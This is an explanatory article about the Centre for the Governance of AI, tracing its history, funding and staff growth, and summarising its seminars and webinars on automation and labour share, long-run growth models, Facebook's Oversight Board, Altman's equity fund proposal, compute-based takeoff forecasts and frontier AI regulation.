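# The seminars, webinars and public events of the Centre for the Governance of AI

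## What GovAI is and what kinds of events it holds

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a non-profit research institute in London. Its staff study AI governance, meaning the laws, norms, institutions and company policies that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and train people who want to enter the field. GovAI also holds events, whose speakers since 2019 have included economists, political scientists, security scholars, the head of an AI company and a British minister. GovAI says on its website that its educational events are meant to strengthen connections between people in the field. It is harder to establish whether they also bring academic research to policymakers, which depends partly on who could attend each event and what GovAI published afterwards.

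Several organisations and events with similar names are unrelated to the institute. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US local governments, holds its own summit. Commercial organisers run conferences called "GovAI Summit". AI Governance Talks is an independent series of meetings in London.

### From a Yale research group to an independent institute

GovAI's annual reports count from 2016, while its website gives 2018 as the founding year. Both dates are defensible. A Global Politics of AI Research Group started at Yale in 2016, and a Governance of AI Program followed at Oxford in 2017. In 2018 Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded GovAI as the successor to both. It was based at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research institute that closed in 2024. GovAI reported a core team of 7 researchers for 2019. For 2020 it reported 9, with a further 21 affiliates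 and collaborators.

GovAI left Oxford in 2021 because Dafoe was offered a senior role at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. GovAI explained in *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* that the university would not let him hold both posts, and that GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his appointment. GovAI also left because a non-profit would have less administration to deal with, and because most of GovAI's members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks.

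A reader of that announcement questioned how an institute co-led by a DeepMind employee could study regulation freely, since AI regulation could affect the share price of DeepMind's owner, Alphabet. The objection applies to the events as well as the research. GovAI replied that it would continue its research on regulation, that it wanted a board on which neither industry, policy nor academia had a majority, and that people with a clear conflict of interest would not take part in the decision concerned. When it relaunched as a non-profit, GovAI named Ben Garfinkel as acting director and Dafoe as president, an advisory role.

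After leaving the university, GovAI worked under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that takes legal responsibility for a project that does not yet have charitable status. In its relaunch announcement, GovAI thanked the Centre for Effective Altruism for temporary sponsorship. GovAI's *Conflict of Interest* policy later named Effective Ventures as the sponsor. Under that policy, the trustees of Effective Ventures held authority over GovAI, and GovAI's own advisory board could make only non-binding recommendations.

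The temporary arrangement lasted until 2024. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes the new structure, in which a US charity controls a British non-profit company and a formal board of directors has replaced the advisory one. Dafoe left the board then. Two of its five current members, Jeffrey Ding and Helen Toner, have spoken at GovAI's public events, so not all speakers are outsiders.

In April 2025 GovAI moved its UK office from Oxford to King's Cross in central London. It had explained in its report for 2024 that London offered more people to recruit and would put its researchers closer to policymakers and other civil society organisations.

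The move came while GovAI was growing fast. Its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), its report for 2024, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) document this growth.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff at the end of the year | about 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Spending (US dollars) | 3.9 million | 6.07 million | 11.9 million |
| Seasonal Fellows (three-month trainees) | 24 | 36 | 81 |
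| Applications for those fellowships | 670 | 9,700 | 18,000 |

The report gives the number of fellows for 2025 as 74 in Garfinkel's opening note but 81 in the later chapter on training. Only 81 fits the 125% rise that GovAI reports in that chapter.

GovAI's named funders in 2025 were Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, along with people who gave through two donation websites. No AI company is among them. Open Philanthropy was the largest funder up to 2024, and Tom Davidson worked there when he presented a draft paper to GovAI in March 2023. It is not clear how much GovAI spends on events. The 2025 accounts group them with travel, lawyers and other contractors, and the whole category came to roughly 20% of spending. Direct event costs were therefore at most about $2.4 million, and probably far lower.

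### Public events, closed events and classes

GovAI's public seminars and webinars are its best-documented events. The first seminars took place in Oxford in 2019, and the webinars began in May 2020. Typically one to three guests speak, and a GovAI researcher or an outside academic questions them. GovAI announced the webinars on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It recommended them to readers considering careers in AI governance or economics, "be it in research, policy, operations", rather than to serving officials, and promised speakers from outside the movement.

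GovAI has also helped to run workshops. In January 2020 it hosted one on AI and international stability, which FHI held with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Later that year it co-organised two workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, one on cooperation between AI systems and people and one on the social effects of AI research.

When GovAI relaunched, it promised a first AI governance conference within the coming year, but the conference described in its annual reports did not take place until November 2024. GovAI ran it jointly with what is now the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. As at an academic conference, researchers submitted papers and presented the ones the organisers accepted. Guests came from universities, AI companies and civil society.

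Roundtables and receptions are closed. GovAI, often with a partner such as the think tank Chatham House, invites a small group to discuss one policy question. It has held some of these meetings under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants report what someone said but not who said it or who attended. That may well make officials and company staff more willing to talk. It also means outsiders can usually learn the date, the subject and perhaps the number of guests, but very little about whether the discussion changed anyone's mind.

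In 2025, GovAI began holding invited talks at its London office. These fall between its open and closed events, because the audience comes by invitation but GovAI publishes the speakers' names.

GovAI's training programmes also include seminars that only participants can attend. In the larger programme, the Seasonal Fellowship, fellows spend three months on a supervised research project of their choice and attend seminars and question-and-answer sessions with experts. The fellowship grew from a group of four with very little structure, and Emma Bluemke, then GovAI's research manager, built much of the present version. In 2025 GovAI ran two cohorts in London, beginning in January and July, and its first in Washington, beginning in October.

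GovAI says about 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. This is a better measure of influence than anything in the annual reports about the webinars, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the seminars or even of the fellowship. GovAI accepted fewer than one in 200 applicants in 2025, and people who can pass that selection would often have found such work anyway.

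The Policy Program is smaller and part-time. GovAI piloted it in early 2023 as an eight-week course for current and future US policy practitioners, with guided reading, workshops and seminars. Sixteen people completed a twelve-week remote version in 2025. Of those who answered the closing survey, 90% said they would strongly recommend the course. That is at most about fourteen people, and the figure measures satisfaction rather than any later effect on policy.

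GovAI planned two more rounds for 2026. The first, from March to May, was closed. The second, from September to November, was for staff of the US Congress and executive branch and for think-tank researchers. If the second round went ahead as planned, its seminars would reach working officials more directly than a public webinar does. The annual reports only outline the teaching in both programmes and do not name the seminar speakers.

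### The events page and its gaps

The main record of the public talks is *AI Governance Seminars*, the events page on GovAI's website. The copy stored in June 2026 has 20 entries: 2 from 2019, 5 from 2020, 4 from 2021, 3 from 2022, 4 from 2023 and 2 from 2024. The latest, dated 11 December 2024, is a talk by Ding about his book on technology and the rise of great powers.

GovAI's talks continued after 2024, although its events page lists none after that year. The 2025 annual report describes several at the London office. The latest available copy of the events page is from June 2026, so entries may have been added since. A copy of GovAI's home page from 16 November 2026 lists five pieces of research and analysis and the 2025 annual report, but no events.

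At least five of the dates on the page also differ from those given in other sources or in the entries' own text.

| Event | Date on the events page | Date given elsewhere | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Horowitz on autonomous weapons | 16 July 2019 | 5 June 2019 | Oxford Talks' *Markus Anderljung*, a university calendar page |
| Daron Acemoglu, Diane Coyle and Joseph Stiglitz on COVID-19 and AI | 13 May 2020 | 20 May 2020 | GovAI's announcement of the webinars |
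| Paul Scharre and Helen Toner on AI and warfare | 9 February 2022 | April 2022 | text of the entry |
| Tom Davidson on the speed of AI progress | 20 April 2023 | March 2023 | text of the entry |
| Webinar on regulating frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models | 29 October 2023 | July 2023 | text of the entry |

In three cases the page's date is later than the event, which would make sense if it records when GovAI posted the summary. In the other two it is earlier, so that explanation doesn't work, but staff may have created those entries in advance. None of the five discrepancies moves an event into a different year, so they don't affect the yearly counts. They do change the order of events within a year. For example, the page dates the July 2023 webinar two days after Acemoglu's talk that October.

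GovAI's events page does not list every event. GovAI offers recordings and transcripts of only "some of our events". Oxford Talks lists four seminars in the series for May and June 2019, but the events page lists only two. The missing two are both by Richard Danzig of the Center for a New American Security, on 14 and 16 May. The page also omits the three workshops held in 2020.

It is less certain that a discussion between Carl Frey, Michael Osborne and Helen Toner, titled "China Won't Win the Race for AI Dominance", took place. Oxford Talks lists it under the *Governance of AI Seminar Series*, alongside three webinars from 2020, but it is missing from the events page and from GovAI's annual report for 2020, which lists the same five webinars as the events page. GovAI may have left the discussion out of both lists, or it may never have happened. A calendar entry is only evidence that an event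 was planned, so the same caution applies in principle to Danzig's two seminars.

The 20 entries are therefore best treated as a minimum count. They are good evidence of who spoke and on what, but weak evidence of how GovAI's activity changed from year to year. The fall from five entries in 2020 to two in 2024 could mean that GovAI held fewer public talks, or only that it published fewer of them.

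Little is known about GovAI's newsletters, which might have filled some of these gaps. In 2021, GovAI invited readers to join a "new mailing list" for updates, and the privacy policy that GovAI (2026) updated in July mentions newsletters for people who sign up. Neither source describes what was sent or how often.

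## The Oxford seminars, 2019 to mid-2021

GovAI's first two listed events were evening talks on security, held in Oxford in June 2019. The other nine took place online between May 2020 and July 2021, and six of them were about how new technology affects jobs, incomes or economic growth.

### Autonomous weapons and computers that can kill

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who had worked in the US Department of Defense, spoke on 5 June 2019 about weapons that can choose and attack targets on their own. The talk was free but, according to Oxford Talks' *When Speed Kills*, open only to members of the university. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he concentrated on how these weapons may act faster than people can and may leave people with less control over choices in battle. He drew on military history to examine how this could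 affect arms races and deterrence.

Deterrence works when each side expects to lose more than it would gain by attacking. Fast weapons could undermine deterrence, because a state that fears losing its forces within minutes has a reason to strike first, or to let machines respond before an officer has checked whether a warning is real. But automation could also process warnings sooner and give leaders more time to decide, so the effect depends largely on which tasks a military automates.

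Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer at Harvard, spoke twelve days later. He argued that security was no longer mainly about keeping data secret, because computers now control machines that can injure people. In the Schneier on Security interview *How to Keep the Internet of Things From Killing Us All*, he said he worried less about a hacker reading his hospital records than about one changing his recorded blood type, and less about a hacked microphone in a car than about disabled brakes.

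Schneier concluded that governments would regulate the internet whether or not the industry liked it. GovAI's *Bruce Schneier and Gillian Hadfield on Securing a World of Physically Capable Computers* describes the remaining choice as one between "smart government regulation and stupid government regulation". Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at the University of Toronto, was due to speak on governance solutions at the same event, although Oxford Talks' *Securing a World of Physically Capable Computers with Bruce Schneier* lists only Allan Dafoe as discussant.

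### COVID-19 and the workers' share of income

The pandemic moved the events online, where anyone could now watch. GovAI ran the new series with Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia. At the first webinar, in May 2020, Dafoe noticed viewers from Portugal, Shanghai and Brazil in the chat. Korinek remarked that streaming let more people attend but could also concentrate attention on a few superstars. He then introduced the panel as "three superstars": Daron Acemoglu of MIT, Diane Coyle of Cambridge and Joseph Stiglitz of Columbia.

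Korinek wanted to know what a sudden loss of jobs could teach economists about losses from automation. Much of the discussion in GovAI's *Daron Acemoğlu, Diane Coyle, and Joseph Stiglitz on COVID-19* concerned the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. Acemoglu said the US labour share had fallen by almost ten percentage points in the roughly 15 years from around 2000, after adjusting for changes in the mix of industries. He and his co-author Pascual Restrepo attributed the fall mostly to automation, and mostly to older forms of it, such as industrial robots and specialised software, rather than AI.

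Acemoglu explained why earlier automation had not done this. In the four decades after the Second World War, he said, machines displaced workers from some tasks while other innovations created new tasks for people, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Over the following 30 years, displacement was 30–40% faster and the creation of new tasks 30–40% slower.

He attributed part of this change to US taxes, which fell much more heavily on labour than on software and equipment. Suppose a worker would do a job for $100, but taxes raise the employer's cost to $125. An untaxed machine that does the job for $110 is cheaper for the employer, even though it uses more resources. The worker loses the job and the economy becomes slightly less productive.

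Acemoglu and Stiglitz both expected COVID-19 to speed up automation. Lockdowns made workers harder to get, and Acemoglu said surveys already showed firms using more AI to replace them, though he admitted there was no hard data yet. Stiglitz added that robots don't catch the coronavirus or need to keep their distance. He also doubted that bringing factories back to rich countries would restore lost jobs, because machines would do the work. Neither estimated the size or timing of the effect, so it is hard to check their predictions against later data.

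Coyle pointed out that automation had accompanied low wage growth and great inequality in the 19th century but rising wages and falling inequality in the 1950s and 1960s. She made no forecast about automation, but she attributed much of the difference between the periods to skills. Working with large datasets was still a craft that people learned from a master, and she wanted to make it more routine and teach it to more people.

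The three differed most when a viewer asked whether everyone would share in the wealth from automation. Stiglitz replied that taxes, intellectual property rules and competition policy could in principle spread the greater wealth so that every group was better off. Acemoglu disagreed "ever so slightly". He said automation did not always raise productivity, and that periods of shared prosperity had depended on other technologies that made workers more valuable. He also doubted that a democracy could stay healthy if most people lived on government payments. His objection is stronger than his polite wording suggests, because if he is right, a government can't let firms automate as they please and repair the damage later through taxes.

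In the end, all three favoured changing what people earn in the market, before any redistribution. Stiglitz suggested putting workers on company boards because workers might choose different technology.

Acemoglu also changed his mind about privacy. His opposition to governments and companies collecting data had been close to extreme, but the pandemic persuaded him that sharing data on infections saved lives. He wanted strict privacy protection to return after the pandemic. Coyle went further, arguing that almost no data is purely personal, because one person's health and location matter to everyone nearby.

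The University of Virginia's Darden School of Business published excerpts from the discussion in *Is COVID-19 Accelerating Automation*, so it reached some readers outside GovAI's audience.

GovAI returned to the subject four times in the next 14 months:

- In June 2020 the political scientist Carles Boix discussed his book on democratic capitalism with Tim Besley, an economist at the London School of Economics, in GovAI's *Carles Boix and Sir Tim Besley on Democratic Capitalism at the Crossroads*. As Boix, in *Democratic capitalism at the crossroads*, later put it, he wanted to know how compatible capitalism and democracy are, and whether growing inequality threatens democracies now.
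- In January 2021 the MIT economist David Autor presented the work of a task force that MIT's president had set up in 2018 to study technology and jobs. The other speakers in GovAI's *David Autor, Katya Klinova, Ioana Marinescu on the Work of the Future* were Katya Klinova, who ran a programme on AI and shared prosperity, and Ioana Marinescu, who studies employers' power to hold down wages.
- Stiglitz came back in May 2021 to talk with Korinek. Korinek opened GovAI's *Joseph Stiglitz & Anton Korinek on AI and Inequality* with the concern that AI could "turbo-charge" an inequality that had been growing for decades. The two continued to work on the problem: Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz (2022), in *Technological Progress and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI could increase poverty worldwide and favour the countries that lead in technology.
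- Klinova returned in July 2021 with Stephanie Bell. GovAI described their subject as the risk that AI would automate or degrade jobs around the world, and how to take account of its effects on workers deliberately. Acemoglu had asked for much the same thing a year earlier, when he called for AI that makes people more productive.

### Explosive growth or an empty planet

The webinar with Ben Jones of Northwestern University and Chad Jones of Stanford covered a longer period. Oxford Talks' *Ben Jones* dates it to 7 October 2020, a week before the date on GovAI's events page. Both speakers started from the theory that new ideas drive economic growth and derived very different futures from it.

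In GovAI's *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*, Chad Jones explained that a billion people can use an idea such as calculus at once, unlike an apple, which only one person can eat. Average income therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, and a larger population can make everyone richer by finding more of them.

A standard version of the model has one main equation:

growth rate of A = c · L^λ · A^(−β)

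Here A is the stock of ideas, L is the number of researchers and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles growth; if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With β = 3, doubling the stock of ideas cuts growth to an eighth unless the number of researchers rises.

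For growth to stay steady, the right-hand side of the equation must be constant. If the number of researchers grows at rate n and ideas grow at rate g, then L^λ grows at λn and A^β grows at βg. These two rates must be equal, so g = λn/β.

With λ = 1 and β = 3, ideas eventually grow by a third of 1% a year if the number of researchers grows by 1% a year. If the number of researchers is constant, long-run growth is zero. The table shows the paths for these two cases and for a shrinking number of researchers, all starting with ideas growing by 1% a year.

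| Yearly change in researchers | Growth of ideas after 100 years | Stock of ideas after 100 years (start = 1) | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1% | 0.44% | 1.83 | Growth settles at 0.33% |
| 0 | 0.25% | 1.59 | Growth fades to zero, but the stock keeps rising without limit |
| −0.5% | 0.18% | 1.50 | The stock never exceeds 1.91 |

Chad Jones was most interested in the case of a shrinking population, in which living standards level off while humanity slowly disappears. He named this result the "empty planet" after a book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson. Most growth models had assumed a constant or growing population. But women in high-income countries were having about 1.7 children on average, below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep the population stable, and the figure for India had fallen from about six to about 2.4. Jones presented this as a study of one force rather than a prediction.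 The table also suggests that the force acts slowly, since after a century the difference between the cases with growing and shrinking numbers of researchers is real but not catastrophic.

Waiting could still do harm. Parents in his model have children because they love them and ignore the chance that a child will discover something useful to everyone. A government could correct for this by encouraging larger families. But as the population falls, the stock of knowledge per person rises, and each further idea adds less. After a long enough delay, even a government that had wanted a growing population would no longer think it worthwhile to have the extra children.

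AI could do research without people. L would then include machines, whose number doesn't depend on birth rates. If the number of machine researchers grew by 30% a year, ideas would grow by 10% a year under the same formula.

Ben Jones described two ways growth could keep accelerating. If machines made all goods, better technology would raise output, and the extra output would pay for more machines. If machines also did all research, and each discovery made the next one easier, income in the equations would become infinite at a finite date. Jones doubted that discoveries would get easier. People may already have found the best ideas, in which case even better researchers would find no more of them.

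He was also sceptical that machines would take over every task. When production needs many different things, the worst-performing task limits total output. Computers had improved exponentially for decades without visibly speeding up economic growth, and he thought this was because transport and other essential activities had not kept up.

Ben Jones used the same reasoning to explain the labour share differently from Acemoglu. In the simplest model, automating half of all tasks gives half of all income to the owners of machines. Ben Jones said this did not happen in the 20th century because automated products became so cheap that people spent a shrinking share of their income on them. Farmers harvest far more sugar beets with machines, for example, but beets are a smaller part of the economy. Acemoglu explained the stable labour share by the creation of new tasks for people. The difference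 matters for policy because workers can keep their share through falling prices alone if Ben Jones is right, whereas Acemoglu's explanation implies that their share depends on the kinds of technology firms develop.

Philip Trammell, an Oxford economist and one of the two discussants, thought explosive growth was neither inevitable nor implausible. He cited an estimate that ideas were getting substantially harder to find. On that estimate, he said, machine researchers could raise the growth rate once but could not make it accelerate forever. This limit seems too strict if machines also make all goods, because the growing output could pay for ever more machine researchers.

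Rachael Ngai of the London School of Economics asked whether it would be easier to produce more human brains or artificial ones. She thought AI would need a long time to replace researchers, partly because video-recognition systems still struggled to identify someone drinking coffee, evidence that is now badly out of date. Her point about birth rates has lasted better. She said childcare subsidies may do little to raise birth rates while women do about three times as much housework and childcare as men.

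Chad Jones ended by asking whether AI would arrive soon enough to prevent the empty planet. He has since developed the argument about bottlenecks with the economist Chris Tonetti. In their February 2026 presentation, summarised by Princeton (2026), full automation leads to infinite income in about two centuries, and workers receive none of it. If people keep some tasks permanently, capital's share of income falls to zero. In every scenario, explosive growth takes decades to arrive.

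### A supreme court for Facebook

GovAI held its webinar on Facebook's Oversight Board shortly before the Board opened. GovAI dates the event to 16 September 2020, but it probably took place after Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg died on 18 September, because Noah Feldman, the main speaker, mentioned a fight then under way over a seat on the US Supreme Court. Murphy (2020), in *Facebook launches oversight board ahead of US election*, reported on 24 September that the Board would start taking cases in mid to late October.

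Feldman, a constitutional lawyer at Harvard, was defending a Board he had thought of himself. In 2017 he had just finished a biography of James Madison, the chief designer of the US constitution, and was staying in California with Sheryl Sandberg, then a senior Facebook executive. On a bicycle ride he decided that Facebook needed something like a constitutional court to settle disputes over what people could post. He took the idea to Sandberg and then advised the company for almost three years.

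The Board had 20 members when Feldman spoke. He said in GovAI's *Noah Feldman, Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, and Gillian Hadfield* that they served three-year terms that renewed automatically, and that Facebook could not dismiss them. An independent trust paid them with money Facebook had provided in advance. They would judge individual decisions against Facebook's content rules and a shorter list of values, such as safety and free expression, and publish their reasons.

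Feldman agreed that Facebook had acted out of self-interest. He said that its managers would otherwise have breached their duty to shareholders, and that people with power rarely give any of it up unless they expect to gain. He thought the public could still trust the arrangement, because Facebook needed to be believed and could no longer get away with a board that only appeared independent. He called this an empirical claim, which nobody could yet test.

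Hadfield's main objection was about scale. Facebook had removed about eight billion pieces of content in 2019, while a court hears very few cases at great expense. She also worried that a small elite would be setting rules for more than two billion people. She wanted many more people to take part, perhaps through machine-learning systems that could detect how users react to different kinds of content, and through smaller communities with their own standards.

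Feldman replied that Facebook had already tried democracy by promising to put major changes to a vote, but too few users took part and small organised groups could capture the result. He also recalled the British online poll to name a ship, which "Boaty McBoatface" won. He thought the Board appealed to Facebook because it gave power away without putting anything to a vote. Published reasons would at least let journalists and campaigners criticise the Board's decisions. This answers the charge of secrecy but does little for the millions of users whose cases the Board would never hear.

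Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, a doctoral researcher at ETH Zurich, praised the worldwide consultation behind the design and the way the trust protected members' pay. She worried that the Board's powers did not cover the worst problems. It would not control the algorithms that determine which posts people see, and it would be too slow to stop something like the live video of the 2019 Christchurch shooting. She was also concerned that regulators might still treat the Board as a solution and leave those problems alone.

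Feldman answered that constitutional courts usually gain power gradually. Some people inside Facebook had feared that the Board would destroy the business, and others that it would be useless. He expected it to grow, and said it could already tell Facebook to write new rules. Fischer described a more modest role, in which the Board would recommend changes and Facebook would have to explain publicly if it did not make them. Dafoe added that disputes over speech were probably the easy case, since limits on advertising or addictive features would cost Facebook more profit.

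Feldman preferred a different model for AI companies, based on the ethics boards that approve or block research at universities and hospitals. A company would promise to submit certain decisions to an outside board that could reject them. The board could, for example, inspect a secret lending algorithm and report publicly on whether the company had tested it properly for discrimination. He said he was toying with creating such a board himself.

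The Oversight Board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in May 2021 but did not rule definitively, as Hendrix (2021) noted in *Taking Stock of Facebook vs. Trump*. Oxford Law Faculty's *Ensuring AI Accountability* (2025) still described the Board as the only model of its kind.

Two other webinars dealt with governments and online information. At one, in November 2020, Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, and Jeffrey Ding, whose book was featured by GovAI in 2024, discussed what censorship means for AI. If a government removes some opinions from the internet, developers who train an AI system on what remains may build the censorship into it.

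In March 2021 Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, described how Taiwan already practised a form of the mass participation that Hadfield had wanted. GovAI's *Audrey Tang and Hélène Landemore on Taiwan’s Digital Democracy* centres on vTaiwan, a process in which citizens, officials and companies gather facts and debate online, with software that uses machine learning to help find agreement. According to Oxford Talks, vTaiwan had handled more than 30 cases, including one on Uber that led to government action. Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, was the discussant. Tang was the only serving minister to speak at any of these 11 events.

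## Webinars after GovAI left Oxford, late 2021 to 2024

GovAI's first listed event as an independent institute was about tax. In GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), Korinek questions Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Korinek wanted to bring them together because he thought technologists and policy experts were too far apart. He joked that AGI meant artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) to Altman, but "adjusted gross income", a figure used to calculate US income tax, to Gale.

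They spoke between 5 January and 4 April 2022. GovAI's report for 2021, which it dates to 5 January 2022, listed both their seminar and a discussion between Paul Scharre and Helen Toner as upcoming, and Korinek told Altman's audience that Scharre's talk was still to come. *Paul Scharre & Helen Toner on AI Capabilities and the Nature of Warfare* (2022) dates that discussion to 4 April. The events page gives 9 February for both events, so its date for the seminar is unreliable. Korinek also said that Holden Karnofsky would give a talk on whether this is the most important century in history, but the events page has no entry for it.

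### A tax on companies and land

Altman had set out his plan in March 2021 in an essay called *Moore's Law for Everything*. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Altman expected AI to have a similar effect on the price of thinking, halving it every 18 months to two years. Wages for mental work would fall with it, and most of the gains would go to people who owned companies or land.

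He proposed an American Equity Fund. Companies above a certain value would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in dollars. The fund would distribute the shares and dollars to every adult citizen.

Altman put the value of US companies at about $50 trillion and privately held land at $30 trillion. A 2.5% tax on that $80 trillion would raise $2 trillion, or $8,000 for each of 250 million adults. He assumed that both values would double in a decade, which would bring the payment to $16,000, but he estimated about $13,500 because the tax would make companies and land less valuable. If a company handed over 2.5% of its shares each year, its original shareholders would still own about 78% of it after ten years.

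Neither man claimed to know the other's field. Gale had read a few pieces about AI in the previous week, and Altman said his economic and policy predictions were "probably bad".

Gale first questioned the speed. Services that need a lot of human time become relatively expensive as other industries grow more productive, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. A haircut takes about as long as it did 300 years ago, and Gale expected healthcare and education to change more slowly than computing. He thought Altman could still claim to be right if productivity doubled every four years in half the economy. That half would then grow 19% a year and the whole economy more than 9% at first, several times the usual rate in rich countries.

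He worried most about how to administer the plan. If a government taxes companies and land, people can move their money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. If it taxes everything, somebody has to value things that aren't for sale, every year and for every person. Altman replied that this was why he wanted to tax companies instead of people. A company has a share price, so it is easy to take a portion of its value. He didn't mind if a billionaire bought a boat, because boats don't grow in value and keep making their owners richer.

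This works well for companies on the stock market, but private companies have no daily share price, and OpenAI was private. The reply also doesn't mention that taxing only listed companies would give companies a reason to stay private.

The philosopher Robert Long asked how the fund would stop companies from moving abroad. Altman said he would look at how much of their revenue came from America, which companies already had to report. He hoped for a single worldwide rate but admitted that at least one country would probably undercut it. Gale thought the international problems could be solved, since the United States already taxes foreign companies on their American income.

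Gale agreed with Altman that raising income tax was the wrong response, because the tax had come to fall more on work and less on capital. He suggested a tax on consumption combined with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. If a 20% tax on spending funded a payment of $12,000 per household, a household that spent $30,000 would pay $6,000 in tax and end up $6,000 ahead, while one that spent $300,000 would end up $48,000 behind. Gale was talking about an economy in which wages were falling, and when Korinek asked what to do if they went to zero, he said he didn't know.

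Ben Garfinkel asked why anyone should hand out shares when the government could tax wealth and pay cash. Gale saw little difference in the short run, but thought people might be more likely to save shares than cash, which could matter after ten or twenty years. Altman gave a political reason. He said someone who receives $3,000 resents Jeff Bezos when Amazon's share price rises, but someone who receives an Amazon share is pleased.

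The economist Daniel Susskind said that people feel solidarity partly because they see others working and paying taxes, and that giving everyone an income, whether in cash or shares, could weaken that. Altman agreed that income was only half the solution and said people would also need "universal basic meaning", which he hoped they would find in art, in making things for their communities and in helping to decide what values AI should have. Gale cited studies in which a basic income reduced work only modestly, and suggested adding a wage subsidy to draw people into jobs. This did not address Susskind's concern about people whose work nobody needs.

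Altman was least convincing on poor countries. Jenny Xiao pointed out that many countries had caught up through cheap labour, which rich countries would no longer need. Altman called for a global solution, then guessed, with low confidence, that low-wage countries would benefit most because things would get cheaper. Gale expected resources to flow towards whichever countries were ahead, which is closer to what Korinek and Stiglitz argued in their own work.

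OpenAI has since changed the plan. The Next Web (2026) reported in April that the company had called for a national wealth fund, paid for partly by AI companies, and for taxes on automated labour. The fund resembles Altman's earlier idea, but the tax is closer to the robot tax that Bill Gates had suggested. At the seminar, Gale had called Gates's proposal "a really bad idea" because he couldn't see how to define a robot. He said that if the term meant any machine that saves labour, it would include a washing machine.

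Korinek took up Susskind's problem again in October 2022, in GovAI's *Anton Korinek & Megan Juelfs on Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022). In their paper of the same name, he and Juelfs argued that if machines drive wages down far enough, society should phase work out, starting with people who produce little and dislike their jobs. Many welfare systems instead push these people to work. Korinek and Juelfs accepted that work can have benefits beyond pay, such as friendships and political stability, and that governments might therefore encourage it for a time. In the long run, they wanted society to find other ways to provide those benefits.

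Acemoglu, one of the speakers at the 2020 webinar on automation, returned in October 2023 to discuss *Power and Progress* with Korinek. In that book, he and Simon Johnson surveyed a thousand years of technology, from medieval mills to AI, and argued that new machines enrich most people only when workers have enough power to claim a share and firms choose technology that makes workers more useful. Acemoglu and Johnson would intervene in what gets built, whereas Altman would let the technology develop and then share out the ownership.

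### A three-year takeoff

All these plans depend on how much time governments would have. Tom Davidson presented a way to estimate it in March 2023, in a draft called *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He defined takeoff as the period between when AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by economic value, and when it could readily do all of them. "Readily" meant that a firm could profitably hand the task to AI after spending less than a year adapting its software and working methods. Davidson was therefore forecasting what AI could do, and actual use might come later.

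His central quantity was effective compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, adjusted for better algorithms:

effective compute = spending × calculations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

If a company spends twice as much on chips that do twice as much computation per dollar, and its algorithms need half as many calculations, its effective compute rises eightfold.

Davidson's best guess was that training an AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10^36 calculations with 2020 algorithms, and that the 20% level would take 10,000 times fewer. Crossing that gap in three years would require effective compute to grow about 21.5-fold a year on average. For example, each year spending could triple while chips became 1.4 times better value and algorithms five times more efficient.

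Those rates change over time in the model. As AI gets more useful, investors spend more on it. Better chips and algorithms come from research, which gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, much as in the growth model Chad Jones presented in 2020. But AI also begins to do some of the research, which speeds up the next round of improvements. Tasks that AI can't yet do slow the process, but they matter less as fewer remain.

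Davidson's central estimate was a takeoff of about three years, with roughly a one-in-four chance that it would take less than one year. The weakest part of the estimate is the size of the gap, because nobody had observed either end of it. At the same 21.5-fold annual growth, a 100-fold gap would take a year and a half to cross, and a million-fold gap four and a half years.

This forecast dates from 2023. By late 2026, direct measurements of how much AI was speeding up AI research had given conflicting results. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research. Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its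 own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). METR's result supports the mechanism in Davidson's model but doesn't test the three-year forecast, because it doesn't measure what share of all cognitive tasks AI can do.

### Rules for frontier AI

In July 2023 GovAI held a webinar on *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues had just published. The paper gives three reasons why ordinary product rules might fail for the most capable models. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse once a model is in use, and copies can spread quickly through open release or theft, after which nobody can recall them.

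They proposed three building blocks:

- **Standards.** Experts and governments would agree on what a careful developer does. This would include testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, letting outsiders examine it, matching the release to the risk, and continuing to watch for new problems afterwards.
- **Visibility.** Developers would register with regulators and report on the models they were building, so that officials knew what was coming.
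- **Enforcement.** Governments could start with voluntary certification, give a regulator power to impose penalties, or require a licence to release a frontier model and perhaps even to train one.

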